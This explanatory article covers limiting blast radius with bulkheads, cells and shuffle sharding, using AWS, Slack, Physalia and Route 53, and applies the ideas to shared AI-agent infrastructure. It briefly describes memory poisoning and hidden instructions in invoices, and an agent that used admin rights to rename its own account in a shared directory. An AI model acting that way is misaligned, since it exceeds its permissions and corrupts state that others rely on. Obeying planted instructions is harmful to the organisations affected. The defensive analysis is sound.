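# Cells, bulkheads and shuffle sharding: limiting how far a fault in shared systems can spread, from cloud services to AI agents

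## What is a blast radius, and why does sharing enlarge it?

In computing, the blast radius of a fault is the share of users, data or work that the fault can harm. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, also calls it the "scope of impact". It supplements an older measure, the percentage of time a system is up, which doesn't show whether an outage hit one customer in a hundred or all of them. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) reports that AWS set its goals as uptime percentages, such as 99.95%, when it began in 2006, and later also focused on how many customers and resources each outage affects.

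Large cloud providers keep the blast radius small by dividing their services into compartments, using patterns such as bulkheads, cells and shuffle sharding. Organisations that run many AI agents face a similar problem, since their agents tend to use the same databases, tools and models. The patterns are documented practice in the cloud, but applying them to whole populations of agents is still mostly a proposal.

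### A company with 1,000 agents

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents in 20 teams of 50. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a function that sends an invoice or searches a warehouse. All 1,000 agents depend on the same three services. They save information for themselves or other agents in one database, the memory store. They find and install tools from one catalogue, the registry. They send requests to the language model through one network service, the model endpoint.

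Each of the 20 teams is a tenant, meaning one of several customers, teams or agent fleets that the same system serves. The tenants have shared state, which is data or configuration that several of them read or write and that can carry a fault from one to another. This includes the records in the memory store and the entries in the tool catalogue.

The company has three good reasons for this arrangement. The first is cost. The 20 teams are rarely all busiest at the same hour, so one shared pool of model servers can be smaller than 20 separate pools combined. The second is shared knowledge. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what agents retain between tasks, lists the gains from retained information: agents avoid repeating work, and they adapt to a user or a codebase without retraining the model. The gains grow when agents can read each other's notes. *Governed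 Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that updates a customer's billing record. The update then affects a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard, the routing of other work and an audit trail. Some of the paper's authors work for the vendor of the memory service they study. The third reason is interoperability. If agents connect to tools and data sources through an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), one team can write a connection to the warehouse system and the other 19 can use it.

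### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between the cause of a problem and the harm that users notice. The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant.

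Suppose one of the company's purchasing agents misreads a supplier's e-mail and writes into the memory store that invoices are due after 90 days, instead of the 30 in the contract. The misreading is the fault and the false record is the error. A failure occurs only if the record is used, for example when a finance agent reads it and pays late. The error can stay in the store for weeks before that happens, and all 1,000 agents can read it.

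*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to agents and identifies three complications. First, ordinary software retries a failed request by repeating it exactly, which lets the receiving system recognise the duplicate, but a language model writes the request again and the new version may differ. Second, a stored record can be intact but wrong; the 90-day record would pass any check for damaged data. Third, agents act on outside systems, and restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo those actions.

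One of their examples, from a simulated software company, shows how a small fault gets into shared state. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns of the run waiting for a reply. The lost time hurt only the agent's own task, but the renamed account was in a directory that the whole company used, and it stayed there after the run ended.

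The blast radius therefore depends less on where a fault starts than on what the faulty component can reach. If 120 of the 1,000 agents use a tool and it stops working, the direct blast radius is 12%. If the tool instead returns wrong prices, and the 120 agents save them in the common memory store, every agent that reads prices there is exposed, including agents that have never called the tool. The blast radius also includes harm to data, even when no service stops. For example, Margalit and colleagues describe a support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents.

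A little arithmetic shows how quickly sharing adds up. Assume, purely for illustration, that each agent has a chance of 1 in 10,000 per day of triggering a fault that disables the services it uses. If every agent had its own private services, each would lose them about once in 27 years, and on an average day 0.1 agents would be out of action. With common services, one agent's fault stops everybody. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 agents triggers a fault on a given day is

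1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095,

or about one day in ten, and on such a day all 1,000 agents stop. The average rises from 0.1 agents a day to about 95. In general, for N agents that each trigger a fault with a small probability q, the expected harm is Nq with private services and roughly N²q with common ones, as long as Nq stays well below 1. The calculation applies only to faults that users of a service trigger and that reach all its other users. Against a broken disk, a large common pool is a protection.

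### Why redundancy is not isolation

Redundancy means keeping spare copies so that a service survives the loss of one. Suppose the company's memory store runs on eight workers, the number used in the example in AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, and any worker can handle any request. If one worker's hardware breaks, the other seven take over its share, and each has about 14% more to do. This works as long as the workers are normally no more than seven-eighths busy, so the company needs little spare capacity. If each worker were down 1% of the time and the breakdowns were independent, the probability of all eight being down at once would be 0.01 to the eighth power, or one in ten million billion.

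That number depends entirely on the breakdowns being independent. For hardware, this assumption is tolerable, though not exact. Brooker and colleagues cite research on traditional data centres which found that after one disk failed, a second was up to nine times as likely as usual to fail within a week. That multiplier fell below 1.5 as the systems aged. Even at nine times the usual rate, two disks seldom fail together. They also warn that redundant designs handle independent failures well but cope poorly when failures come in bursts.

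A poison pill produces such a burst. It is a request or input that makes every worker that processes it fail, usually by triggering a software bug. Suppose an agent sends the memory store a record with a malformed date, which crashes the first worker's program when it reads the record. The agent gets no answer and tries again. The system has detected the failure, so it sends the request to a second worker, which runs the same program and also crashes. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* describes how a caller can repeat this until every instance has failed, at which point the blast radius is, in AWS's words, "everything and everyone".

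The spare workers did not help here. Handing work from a dead worker to a live one normally makes spares useful, but this time it carried the pill through the whole group. A ninth worker would have delayed the failure by only one retry. Limiting how many requests a customer may send does not help much either, since eight requests are enough to kill all eight workers. A stricter limit on retries would help somewhat. An agent that gave up after three retries, or four attempts in all, would kill four workers and leave four. But those four would carry twice their usual load, and if they were more than half busy before, they would be overloaded.

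The outcome is harder to predict with agents because an agent can rewrite a request when it retries, as Wang and colleagues describe. The model might happen to write the date correctly the second time, which would end the chain of crashes. It might also write a slightly different harmful request, which would get past a filter that blocks only exact copies of the first.

AWS's *Overview of the framework*, part of a guide to analysing resilience, lists redundancy and fault isolation as separate properties of a reliable system. Redundancy removes single points of failure. Fault isolation keeps the damage within a boundary chosen in advance when something does fail. The company with eight workers has redundancy but no fault isolation.

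### Five kinds of fault

The same AWS guide sorts failures into five categories: single points of failure, excessive load, excessive latency, misconfigurations and bugs, and shared fate, in which a fault crosses a boundary that should have contained it. AWS's *Four Things Everyone Should Know About Resilience* illustrates shared fate with a chain of crashing servers much like the one above. These categories are based on which property the system has lost. Grouping faults by how they spread is more useful for judging whether a given compartment would stop them. That gives five kinds to distinguish: overload, poison pills, bad deployments, corrupted or hostile content, and defects common to every copy.

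Overload occurs when demand for a resource exceeds its capacity. One team's agents might get stuck in a loop and send so many requests to the model endpoint that the other 19 teams have to wait in the queue. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, names overload as the most common cause of failures that spread from server to server, and explains how retries make it worse. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers send those again a second later on top of the normal traffic, so 10,200 arrive, then 10,300, and so on until the server may crash and leave its load to the others. Retries at several levels multiply. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, a single user action can become 64 attempts on the database at the bottom.

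A fault that looks small can also cause overload. In another of Google's examples, a service has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second and takes a tenth of a second to handle each, so about 100 threads are busy. Then part of the storage becomes unavailable, and 5% of the requests hang until they time out after 100 seconds. Those 50 requests a second would occupy 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, and the healthy requests need another 95. With only 1,000 threads, the service can handle 1,000 / 5,095, or 19.6%, of its requests. About 80% of requests therefore fail, although the storage fault directly affected only 5%, because all requests use the same pool of threads.

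Unlike overload, a poison pill can cause a failure regardless of traffic volume. Google's engineers call this kind of request a "Query of Death". It spreads through retries and queues.

A bad deployment is a faulty change that the operators send out, such as a new software version or an altered setting. At the example company, it could be an update to the tool catalogue that describes the payment tool's amount field as euros when the tool expects cents. Every agent that looks up the tool afterwards gets the wrong description, and every spare copy of the catalogue holds the same entry. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* states that a failure or change in an undivided application affects 100% of customers. Somebody made the faulty change at a known time and can often reverse it, so Google advises engineers to look at recent changes early in a spreading failure.

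Corrupted or hostile content is harder to notice, because every server can be healthy while the information on them is false or malicious. The 90-day payment record is an example without an attacker. An attacker can also get an agent to save an instruction in the memory store during a seemingly ordinary conversation. Ding and colleagues point out that such an entry can become active long after the attacker's session ends, and that checking the current prompt does not repair the harm because it is already in stored data. Spare copies of the store also contain the entry. An agent that reads it may write its own conclusions back into the store or send them to other agents. The fault is then contagious, because the agents it damages pass it on. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, says that the way agents are connected and share memory determines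 how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares agents with conventional networks of computers and finds many of the same problems in both. But it notes that models of conventional systems often assume clearly defined ways of failing, whereas the failures of language models can be "semantic and probabilistic". An agent with a false belief is harder for its neighbours to detect than a crashed worker, because it keeps answering.

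The last kind is a defect common to every copy of a component. All 1,000 agents in the example use the same language model. If that model tends to follow instructions hidden in the text of an invoice, every agent has the weakness, and giving each one its own memory store, tools and endpoint for the same model would not remove it. When several compartments fail at once because of something they have in common, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Poison pills also depend on a bug that all the workers have, but a pill has to reach each worker in turn, so a barrier that stops the request protects the workers behind it. A common defect may cause failures without any request passing between workers. For example, if all eight workers of the memory store rely on security certificates that expire at midnight, they all stop at midnight.

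## How do bulkheads and cells divide a system?

In the Google example above, requests that hung on a storage fault took up nearly all of a service's threads, so most other requests failed too. A bulkhead prevents this by capping the number of threads any one use can take. The name comes from shipbuilding, where bulkheads divide a hull into watertight compartments so that one hole does not sink the ship.

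Michael Nygard, a software developer, described the bulkhead pattern in his book *Release It!* (2007). In O'Reilly's extract, *Pattern5.3 Bulkheads*, he calls the principle "damage containment" and says its most common form is separate physical servers. His 2008 slides, *Failure Comes in Flavors*, add smaller partitions, such as separate groups of threads within a program. In his example there, two services, Foo and Bar, both depend on a third, Baz. A surge of requests from Foo can use up Baz's capacity and leave none for Bar. If Baz's operators split its servers into one pool for Foo and one for Bar, the surge harms only Foo, and they can restart or upgrade each pool separately.

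### A bulkhead inside one program

Little's law gives the number of threads a program needs. On average, the number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes:

requests in progress = arrival rate × duration

A hypothetical invoicing service has 200 threads. It receives 300 ordinary requests a second, each lasting 0.2 seconds, so they occupy 60 threads. It also receives 10 requests a second that need a credit check from an outside company. The check normally takes 0.1 seconds, so these requests occupy one thread.

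When the credit checks slow to 30 seconds each, they need 10 × 30 = 300 threads, more than the whole pool. The spare threads run out after about 14 seconds. From then on the service needs 360 threads and has 200, so it can accept only about 56% of its requests. The other 44% fail, although only 3% of requests involve a credit check.

Suppose the programmers had given the credit checks a separate pool of 50 threads. That pool fills up in five seconds. It then completes about 1.7 checks a second (50 / 30) and immediately rejects the other 8.3. Credit checks are mostly unavailable, but everything else still has 150 threads and needs only 60. Failures drop from 44% of all requests to less than 3%.

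A time-out, which abandons a call after a fixed period, would also have helped. If the service abandoned each check after two seconds, the checks would hold only 10 × 2 = 20 threads. But if a surge then brought 100 checks a second, they would again need all 200 threads. A separate pool limits the threads the checks can hold whether the arrival rate or the call duration, the two numbers multiplied in Little's law, rises. Nygard recommends using time-outs and separate pools together with a circuit breaker, code that stops calling a dependency after too many failures and tries again later.

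Netflix built this kind of bulkhead into Hystrix, its open-source library for calls between services. As InfoQ (2012) reported, Hystrix gave each dependency its own thread pool, so that a slow dependency filled only that pool. Programmers could instead use a semaphore, a counter that limits how many calls run at once and rejects the rest, but it could not time out a call that was already running. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* suggests the libraries resilience4j and Polly for the same job. It also warns that the pattern may not suit projects that cannot accept less efficient use of resources. In the invoicing example, 49 of the 50 reserved threads are idle on a normal day.

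Thread pools protect against slowness and overload, but they all run inside the same program. A poison pill that crashes the program stops every pool, and a faulty new version replaces the code for all of them at once. A bulkhead can be as small as a limit on threads, whereas a cell is a complete, independent copy of the service. That difference matters for crashes and faulty releases, although Microsoft treats "bulkhead architecture" and "cell-based architecture" as two names for the same thing.

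### From one service to ten cells

Suppose the invoicing service has 1,000 business customers and runs on 30 servers with one database. Its operators could divide it into ten cells, each with three servers, its own database and 100 customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) notes that a service with 30 servers can still have 30 after it is divided. Ideally, the cells share no databases or file stores and never call each other. AWS also encourages operators to give each cell its own cloud account. If one cell fails, the 900 customers in the other cells should notice nothing.

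The operators first choose a partition key, the attribute of a request that determines which cell handles it. For an invoicing service, the customer's identifier is an obvious choice, because nearly every request contains it and one customer's invoices rarely involve another's. AWS calls this following the "grain" of the service. For the company with 1,000 agents, the team might be the key, but only if agents seldom need other teams' data. If one customer outgrows a cell, AWS suggests adding a second attribute to the key. The invoicing service could use both customer and country, so that a multinational's French and Brazilian invoices can go to different cells.

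The operators then need a rule that assigns each key to a cell. AWS describes four such rules, two of which use a hash, a number that a program computes from the customer's identifier. The hash looks random but is always the same for the same customer.

| Method | How it assigns a customer | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mapping | A table lists every customer with its cell | Operators can place and move each customer individually | The table grows with the number of customers, and routing depends on it |
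| Ranges | Each cell takes a range of identifiers, such as 1 to 100 | The table is much smaller | Several very busy customers may fall into one range |
| Modulo | The program divides the hash by the number of cells, and the remainder gives the cell | Customers spread evenly, with almost nothing to store | A change in the number of cells moves most customers |
| Consistent hashing | In a common version, the hash picks one of many fixed buckets, and a table assigns the buckets to cells | A new cell takes over only some buckets | The spread can be uneven |

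Adding a cell under the modulo method forces most customers to move. When the service grows from 10 cells to 11, a customer stays in place only if its hash leaves the same remainder after division by 10 and by 11. This holds for one hash in 11, so about 909 of the 1,000 customers have to move, along with their data. With buckets, operators can reassign about one-eleventh of the buckets to the new cell, and only about 91 customers move. AWS mentions tens of thousands of buckets as a typical number, which lets operators shift load in small steps.

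AWS advises operators to add an override table that sends particular customers to particular cells, whichever rule they choose, though full mapping already allows this. Operators can use the table to put a customer whose requests keep crashing servers alone in a quarantine cell, to run tests, or to place a customer with unusually heavy traffic.

### The router and the control plane

Customers should not have to know which cell they are in. They send requests to one address, where a cell router reads the key, looks up the cell and forwards the request. AWS describes the router as the "thinnest possible layer", because all customers depend on it and a bug there can affect every cell. AWS therefore advises against putting business rules in the router. For example, the invoicing service should check a customer's credit limit inside the cell.

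AWS suggests several ways to build a router. Operators can give each customer a domain name that leads directly to the right cell. They can also use a gateway that looks up the customer in a database, or a group of servers that keep the whole map of customers to cells in memory. If requests arrive through a message queue, the router can pass each message from the queue to the right cell. An AWS reference design stores several independent copies of the map so that losing one does not stop routing.

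The router and the cells form the data plane, which handles customers' requests. The control plane creates cells, assigns new customers to them, moves customers between them and installs new versions. AWS advises operators to make the data plane statically stable, which means it keeps working in its existing state when something it depends on fails.

For example, the control plane writes the map to a file store, and the routers load it and keep copies in memory. If the control plane and the file store both fail, the routers still send requests to the right cells. The invoicing service cannot accept a new customer until the repair, but its 1,000 existing customers can keep working. One reason for this separation, according to AWS, is that control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes. In a crisis, a control plane should also stop rather than distribute wrong information,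 while a data plane should continue even if its information is slightly out of date.

### Choosing a size, moving customers and releasing software

A cell's size determines the blast radius of a fault that stays inside it. With 10 equal cells, one failure reaches 10% of customers, and with 100 cells it reaches 1%. Smaller cells are also easier to test. Few companies could afford to regularly simulate the traffic of all their customers, but they can load one cell until it breaks to find its limit. Larger cells waste less capacity, and having fewer of them makes the system easier to run. A cell also has to be big enough for the largest customer, unless the operators are willing to split that customer across several cells.

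AWS insists that cells have a fixed maximum size. If a cell handles 10,000 requests a second in tests, the operators set a limit safely below that and add another cell when demand grows. Without a limit, the cells of a successful service would slowly grow back into a few large systems of a size that nobody has tested. Some customers may want a cell to themselves, and AWS says a surprising number are willing to pay for one.

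Customers grow, so operators need a way to move them. Suppose one retailer comes to use 40% of its cell's capacity and the operators want to give it a dedicated cell. AWS divides the move into four steps:

1. The operators copy the retailer's data to the new cell. The old copy still counts as the correct one.
2. They make the new copy the correct one.
3. They redirect requests that still arrive at the old cell.
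4. They delete the data from the old cell.

The hard part comes between copying the retailer's data and switching to the new copy, because the retailer keeps issuing invoices. Either the new copy has to catch up with every change, or the service has to stop accepting changes briefly. AWS leaves the exact method to each system. The redirect is necessary because some routers may still hold an old map. While it lasts, some of the retailer's requests depend on two cells, a kind of link that cells should avoid, so AWS advises keeping such links short-lived. It also advises building the mechanism for moving customers before anyone needs it urgently. A company with a running service can treat it as "cell zero", put a router in front of it and move customers out gradually.

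Cells also let a company release software in waves. The operators can install a new version in one cell first and watch for errors before continuing. If the new version of the invoicing service calculates tax wrongly and somebody notices during the first wave, 100 customers have wrong invoices and the operators restore the old version. But this works only if the bug appears before the next waves. If the operators update one cell an hour and the bug takes three and a half hours to appear, it will already be in four cells.

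### Do cells make a service more available?

Dividing a service into ten cells does not necessarily increase its availability. Suppose the undivided invoicing service fails twice a year for three hours each time. Every customer loses six hours a year, which means 99.93% availability. If each cell fails as often and for as long after the division as the whole service used to, the operators have 20 failures a year to deal with instead of two. Each failure affects 100 customers instead of 1,000, but each customer still loses six hours a year.

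The general calculation is short. If each of n cells fails f times a year for d hours, there are n × f failures a year, and each affects 1/n of the customers. The average customer loses

n × f × d × (1/n) = f × d hours,

and n has dropped out. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* accepts this as the natural conclusion, but argues that cells fail less often and recover faster. A cell has a size that its operators have tested, so it is less likely to hit an unknown limit. When it does fail, they have fewer machines to examine and repair. If failures in the example fell from two a year to 1.5, and from three hours to two, customers would lose three hours a year instead of six.

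Both effects are plausible, but AWS gives no figures for them. Cells also add parts that can fail, such as the router. If the router went down for everyone for one hour a year, the gain in the example would shrink from three hours to two. If the cells failed as often and for as long as the old service, the router's hour would raise customers' downtime from six hours to seven. Average availability is therefore a weak reason to adopt cells unless a company has measured its own failures. The stronger reason is that cells make a total outage much less likely, provided they do not fail together.

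AWS asks whether it is better for all customers to see 5% of their requests fail, or for 5% of customers to see every request fail. The average failure rate is the same in both cases. If failures are random and a program can safely try again, spreading them across all customers is much better. A second attempt fails 5% of the time, so only one request in 400 fails twice. But many user actions depend on several requests. If opening a page takes 20 requests and any failure spoils it, the page loads only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time. A 5% failure rate then makes the service nearly unusable for everybody, and confining the failures to 5% of customers looks better.

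The choice also depends on how a complete outage affects a customer. Being unable to issue invoices for three hours may only annoy a shop, but an outage could be far worse for a hospital or a payment system, even if the other 95% of customers are unaffected. AWS recommends cells mainly for services where interrupting all customers at once is unacceptable, including some in finance. It does not recommend them for every workload, since they add infrastructure, tools and complexity.

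### Where cells stop helping

Cells mainly keep overload and bad deployments from spreading. They don't protect a customer when something its own cell depends on fails. AWS states that it did not design cells as failover domains, meaning that one cell isn't meant to take over another's work.

This matters most when a whole data centre fails. AWS groups its data centres into availability zones, which are isolated from each other within a region. If operators place each cell in a single zone and divide the cells evenly among three zones, losing one zone stops a third of the cells and cuts off a third of the customers. The operators can accept this or keep a replica of each cell in another zone. Replicas cost more, and AWS warns that the link that copies data between a cell and its replica can break the isolation. For most services, AWS prefers cells that each span several zones. Such a cell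 can survive the loss of a zone, but its operators have less control when a zone is only partly broken.

Calls between cells also let a fault in one cell affect requests that start in another. If a request needs k different cells out of n, and the cells are equally busy, the failure of one cell stops k/n of such requests. With ten cells, a request that stays in one cell has a 10% chance of hitting the broken one. A request that needs three cells has a 30% chance, and a report that adds up all customers' invoices fails every time. Some requests can't avoid using several cells, but AWS advises keeping them to a minority and sending them through the router again instead of letting cells call each other directly.

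Programs that call a divided service also have to take its divisions into account. Suppose one of the ten invoicing cells fails, and 10% of a shopping website's calls to the service fail as a result. If the website's circuit breaker treats the invoicing service as a single dependency and trips at a 10% failure rate, it will also cut off the nine healthy cells. Mike Haken of AWS, quoted in InfoQ (2025), says Amazon matches its circuit breakers to a dependency's expected fault domains, such as a single partition or host.

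All cells still share the router, however simple it is, and other shared parts are easy to overlook. In AWS's reference design, every cell also sends its changes to one central data store for analysis, and a central dashboard collects the state of all cells. A failure in either need not stop the cells, but operators who rely on one dashboard could lose sight of all ten cells at once.

### Slack: cells that can take over from each other

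Slack, which runs a messaging service for workplaces, built cells for the purpose that AWS's guide excludes. On 30 June 2021, a faulty network link impaired the connection between one of its cloud provider's availability zones and the others. Slack's service was degraded for 48 minutes, then for another nine when the repaired link failed again. Slack had servers in several zones so that it could survive the loss of one, and its engineers asked why users had noticed the fault.

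This happened because servers in every zone called servers in all the others. A single user action, such as loading a channel's messages, could trigger hundreds of internal calls, all of which had to succeed. The fault was also a gray failure, in which a component appears to work from some parts of a system but not from others. Servers inside the affected zone could reach each other but had trouble reaching the rest, while to servers elsewhere the affected zone appeared to be down. This was hard for software to resolve. The engineers could see the problem at once on their graphs, but they had no quick way to make all their systems avoid the zone.

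Over about a year and a half, Slack moved its most critical user-facing services to a design it calls siloing. Each service has a copy in every zone, and each copy exchanges requests only with services in the same zone. To empty a zone, engineers change the settings of the load balancers that receive users' requests. The balancers let current requests finish and send new ones to other zones. Slack wanted to remove as much traffic as possible within five minutes, and the new settings take effect within seconds. Engineers can later send 1% of traffic back to test whether the zone has recovered.

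Slack's cells differ from the ones in AWS's guide because no customer belongs to a particular cell. Slack can therefore move every customer out of a broken zone, which AWS's cells alone would not allow. But Slack's cells probably protect less well against a harmful request, because if it crashes servers in one zone, the load balancers may send the next attempt to another. Also, if Slack empties one of three equal zones, the other two each have to handle 50% more work. And Slack acknowledges that it could not silo every service. Its main database, for example, requires one particular server to accept each change.

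Slack later found that its zones were also connected through the system that configures its servers. All production servers took their settings from one source. Even when Slack staggered updates to existing servers, new servers immediately picked up the latest settings, including bad ones, so dozens or hundreds of servers could start with a broken configuration during a rapid expansion. Slack therefore divided the source into six, named prod-1 to prod-6, and assigned new servers to them by availability zone.

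Few companies seem to have gone this far. A short summary on downes.ca lists the delivery company DoorDash as another adopter of zone-based cells, but describes adoption of bulkheads in general as low, mostly because they add complexity.

### Physalia: a cell for every disk

AWS took the idea much further in Physalia, the database that Brooker and colleagues describe. It supports Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS), which provides virtual disks to customers' virtual machines. EBS keeps each disk, or volume, on two servers, a primary and a replica. If the two lose contact, EBS needs a record to determine which copy is valid, because diverging copies would corrupt the customer's data. EBS used to keep this record in a database that also handled other traffic, and an overload there during a 2011 outage prompted the new design.

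Physalia gives every volume its own partition key and every key its own cell, so there are millions of cells. Each cell has seven nodes, which are copies of the software running on different servers. The nodes agree on each change using Paxos, a procedure that works as long as more than half of them can communicate, so a cell can lose three nodes and keep running.

Using seven nodes per cell is a compromise. Suppose each node is down 1% of the time and nodes fail independently. A cell of three nodes, which needs two to work, would be unavailable about 3 times in 10,000. A cell of seven, which needs four, would be unavailable about 3 times in 10 million. But larger cells are less available when each node is more likely to be down than up. If each node has a 60% chance of being down, a cell of seven works only 29% of the time, a cell of three 35%, and a single node 40%. Brooker and colleagues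 considered such large failures rare but real. More nodes also store the data more safely, but they require more communication.

In Physalia, each node belongs to many cells, and the control plane tries to give every node a different mix of them. If a poison pill crashes the software on all seven nodes of one cell, each of the other cells on those nodes should lose only a few of its own seven nodes and keep working.

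The control plane also places each cell near the volume and the virtual machine that use it. A volume can't use its cell if a broken network link separates them, and the cell isn't needed if the virtual machine and both storage servers are down. In a simplified data centre, all seven nodes would be in the same row of racks as the volume, spread across at least three racks, and no power supply would serve a majority of them. When a customer attaches the volume to a machine elsewhere, the control plane replaces the nodes one at a time with closer ones, usually within a minute.

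The designers added a second division for software releases. They give each node a colour and build each cell from nodes of a single colour. Nodes of different colours do not communicate, and operators update one colour at a time. Fault tolerance can hide a bad release. A cell with three broken nodes still works, so the release might show no symptoms until it has reached more than half the nodes. With colours, operators can compare the updated colour with the others and stop the release if they see a problem.

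By 2020, Physalia ran in more than 60 availability zones. Brooker and colleagues measured how often the primary copy of a volume could reach the configuration database on the first attempt in one data centre, before and after the switch to Physalia. Availability improved, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 times. This is better evidence than AWS's general guide provides, but it does not isolate the effect of cells. Physalia replaced the whole earlier system, and its careful placement of nodes probably contributed too. In simulations, a simple placement method alone made a loss of availability up to four times less likely than with a single central database.

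Physalia's cells still shared a control plane, which contributed to an early incident. A bug in the deployment tools put an old version of the software on a few nodes. That version didn't support one condition, so the nodes ignored it and the data in their cells diverged. The control plane then treated the damaged cells as empty and deleted them. The engineers fixed the problem quickly, with little effect on customers. They then limited how fast the control plane can make changes and gave operators a "big red button" that stops it.

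## How does shuffle sharding protect customers who share machines?

If one customer's request crashes every server in a cell, the other customers in that cell lose the service too. Shuffle sharding protects most of them by giving each customer its own small combination of servers from a common pool. Two customers may share some servers but rarely all of them, so a customer that disables its own servers usually leaves every other customer with at least one that works.

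AWS developed the method for Route 53, its service for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as amazon.com into the numerical addresses of servers. Customers wanted to point their domain names at AWS services whose addresses changed constantly, and a DNS design decision from the 1980s meant that AWS could offer this only by hosting the domains itself. Hosting them made AWS a target for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic from many machines. According to AWS, thousands of these attacks hit domains every day. AWS could not keep up by buying more servers, because each one cost thousands of dollars and an attacker could add fake clients for pennies. Filtering equipment for every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the launch by months. The engineers wanted to spend money only on domains under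 attack, so they had to keep an attack on one domain from disrupting the others.

### Dealing workers like cards

AWS compares the method to dealing hands from a pack of cards. Suppose a service has eight workers and deals two to each tenant. One way to do this comes from Kubernetes' *KEP-1040* (2019), a design document for Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many servers. It starts from a hash of the tenant's identifier. If the hash is 1,003, the program takes two steps:

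1. It divides 1,003 by 8, the number of workers, and gets 125 with a remainder of 3. Counting from zero, 3 means the fourth worker.
2. It divides 125 by 7, the number of workers left, and gets 17 with a remainder of 6. Counting from zero again, 6 means the seventh of the remaining workers, which is worker 8.

The tenant therefore has workers 4 and 8. Any program that knows the rule can work this out without looking it up in a table. The two steps have 8 × 7 = 56 possible outcomes, but 4 and 8 is the same pair as 8 and 4, so there are 28 pairs. In general, with n workers and k per tenant, the number of combinations is

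C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

Now the tenant with workers 4 and 8 sends a poison pill and crashes both. For a second tenant with a random hand, the probability of sharing exactly j workers with the first is

C(k, j) × C(n − k, k − j) / C(n, k)

If each tenant is randomly assigned two of eight workers, a second tenant shares both workers with the first with probability 1/28, one worker with probability 12/28 and none with probability 15/28. So if the first tenant takes down both of its workers, about 3.6% of the other tenants lose both of theirs. If the workers were divided into four fixed pairs instead, 25% would lose both.

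Giving each tenant more workers makes a complete match rarer. With four workers out of eight there are 70 combinations, so only one tenant in 70 would lose all its workers. (One AWS article gives 1/56 for two workers each and 1/1,680 for four, but those figures count the same combination more than once.) The drawback is that more tenants lose at least one worker. Only one tenant in 70 would keep all four, and 17 in 70 would lose at least three.

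### Why callers must retry

In the example with hands of two, 43% of the other tenants still have one working worker and one that has crashed. If their programs choose between the two at random and give up after one failure, half of their requests fail. Over all the other tenants, the share of failed requests is then

1/28 + ½ × 12/28 = 25%,

exactly the same as with four fixed pairs. The advantage of shuffle sharding appears only when callers try their other worker, which brings the failures down to 3.6%. Retries are safe here, although they were what spread the poison pill in the undivided service, because the harmful tenant can retry only on its own two workers.

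If an affected tenant's program waits one second for an answer from a crashed worker before retrying, half of the tenant's requests arrive a second late, unless the program remembers which worker failed.

Partial overlap also puts extra load on the surviving workers. Suppose the service has 28 equally busy tenants, one for each pair of workers. Each worker serves seven tenants and does half of the work for each, so it carries 3.5 units of load, where one unit is one tenant's work. After workers 4 and 8 crash, each of the remaining six has two tenants that now send it all their requests, so its load rises by 29%, to 4.5 units. If the workers were more than 78% busy before the crash, they become overloaded, and even tenants that shared no workers with the harmful one suffer. With fixed pairs, the surviving workers would get no extra work.

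If requests wait in queues, the service can choose a queue for the caller. AWS Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, does this for requests that don't need an immediate answer. In *Handling billions of invocations*, Aleksandrov and Pandey describe a design that gives each tenant a few random queues and puts each new request in the shortest of them. With 100 queues, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. When one tenant floods its queues, new requests from tenants that share some of them go to their other, shorter queues. The system can also move a tenant with heavy but legitimate traffic to a queue of its own.

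A fixed assignment can still leave an unlucky customer sharing machines with a noisy one permanently. *SFQ*, by the AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2026), combines shuffle sharding with a 1990 algorithm by Paul McKenney, which assigned each network conversation to a single queue and changed the assignment from time to time. In Brooker's version, each customer has a small set of queues that changes periodically, and each new request goes to the shortest queue in the set. This suits slow queues better than requests that crash workers (poison pills), because a customer sending such requests would harm a new group of customers after every reshuffle.

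### Route 53's name servers

Route 53 answers queries about domains using 2,048 name servers, which are virtual because AWS can move them between physical machines. Each domain is assigned four of them, out of about 730 billion possible combinations. AWS also guarantees that no two domains share more than two name servers, so if an attack on one domain overwhelms all four of its servers, every other domain still has at least two others.

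The real number of combinations is smaller, because AWS restricts which four name servers a domain can have. *A Case Study in Global Fault Isolation* explains that AWS divides the name servers into four "stripes", whose names end in different top-level domains such as .com, .net and .org, and gives each customer domain one from each stripe. If the stripes are equal, each has 512 name servers, and there are 512^4, or about 69 billion, combinations. The limit on overlap reduces this to at most 512^3, or about 134 million, domains, because no two domains can have the same name servers in the first three stripes without sharing too many. About one in 128 other domains would share at least one name server with a domain under attack.

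DNS suits shuffle sharding because it already includes retries. A user's computer sends its question to a resolver, usually run by an internet provider, and the resolver asks one of the domain's four name servers. If that server doesn't answer, the resolver can ask another. In AWS's experiments, about 80% of resolvers used the name server that answered fastest.

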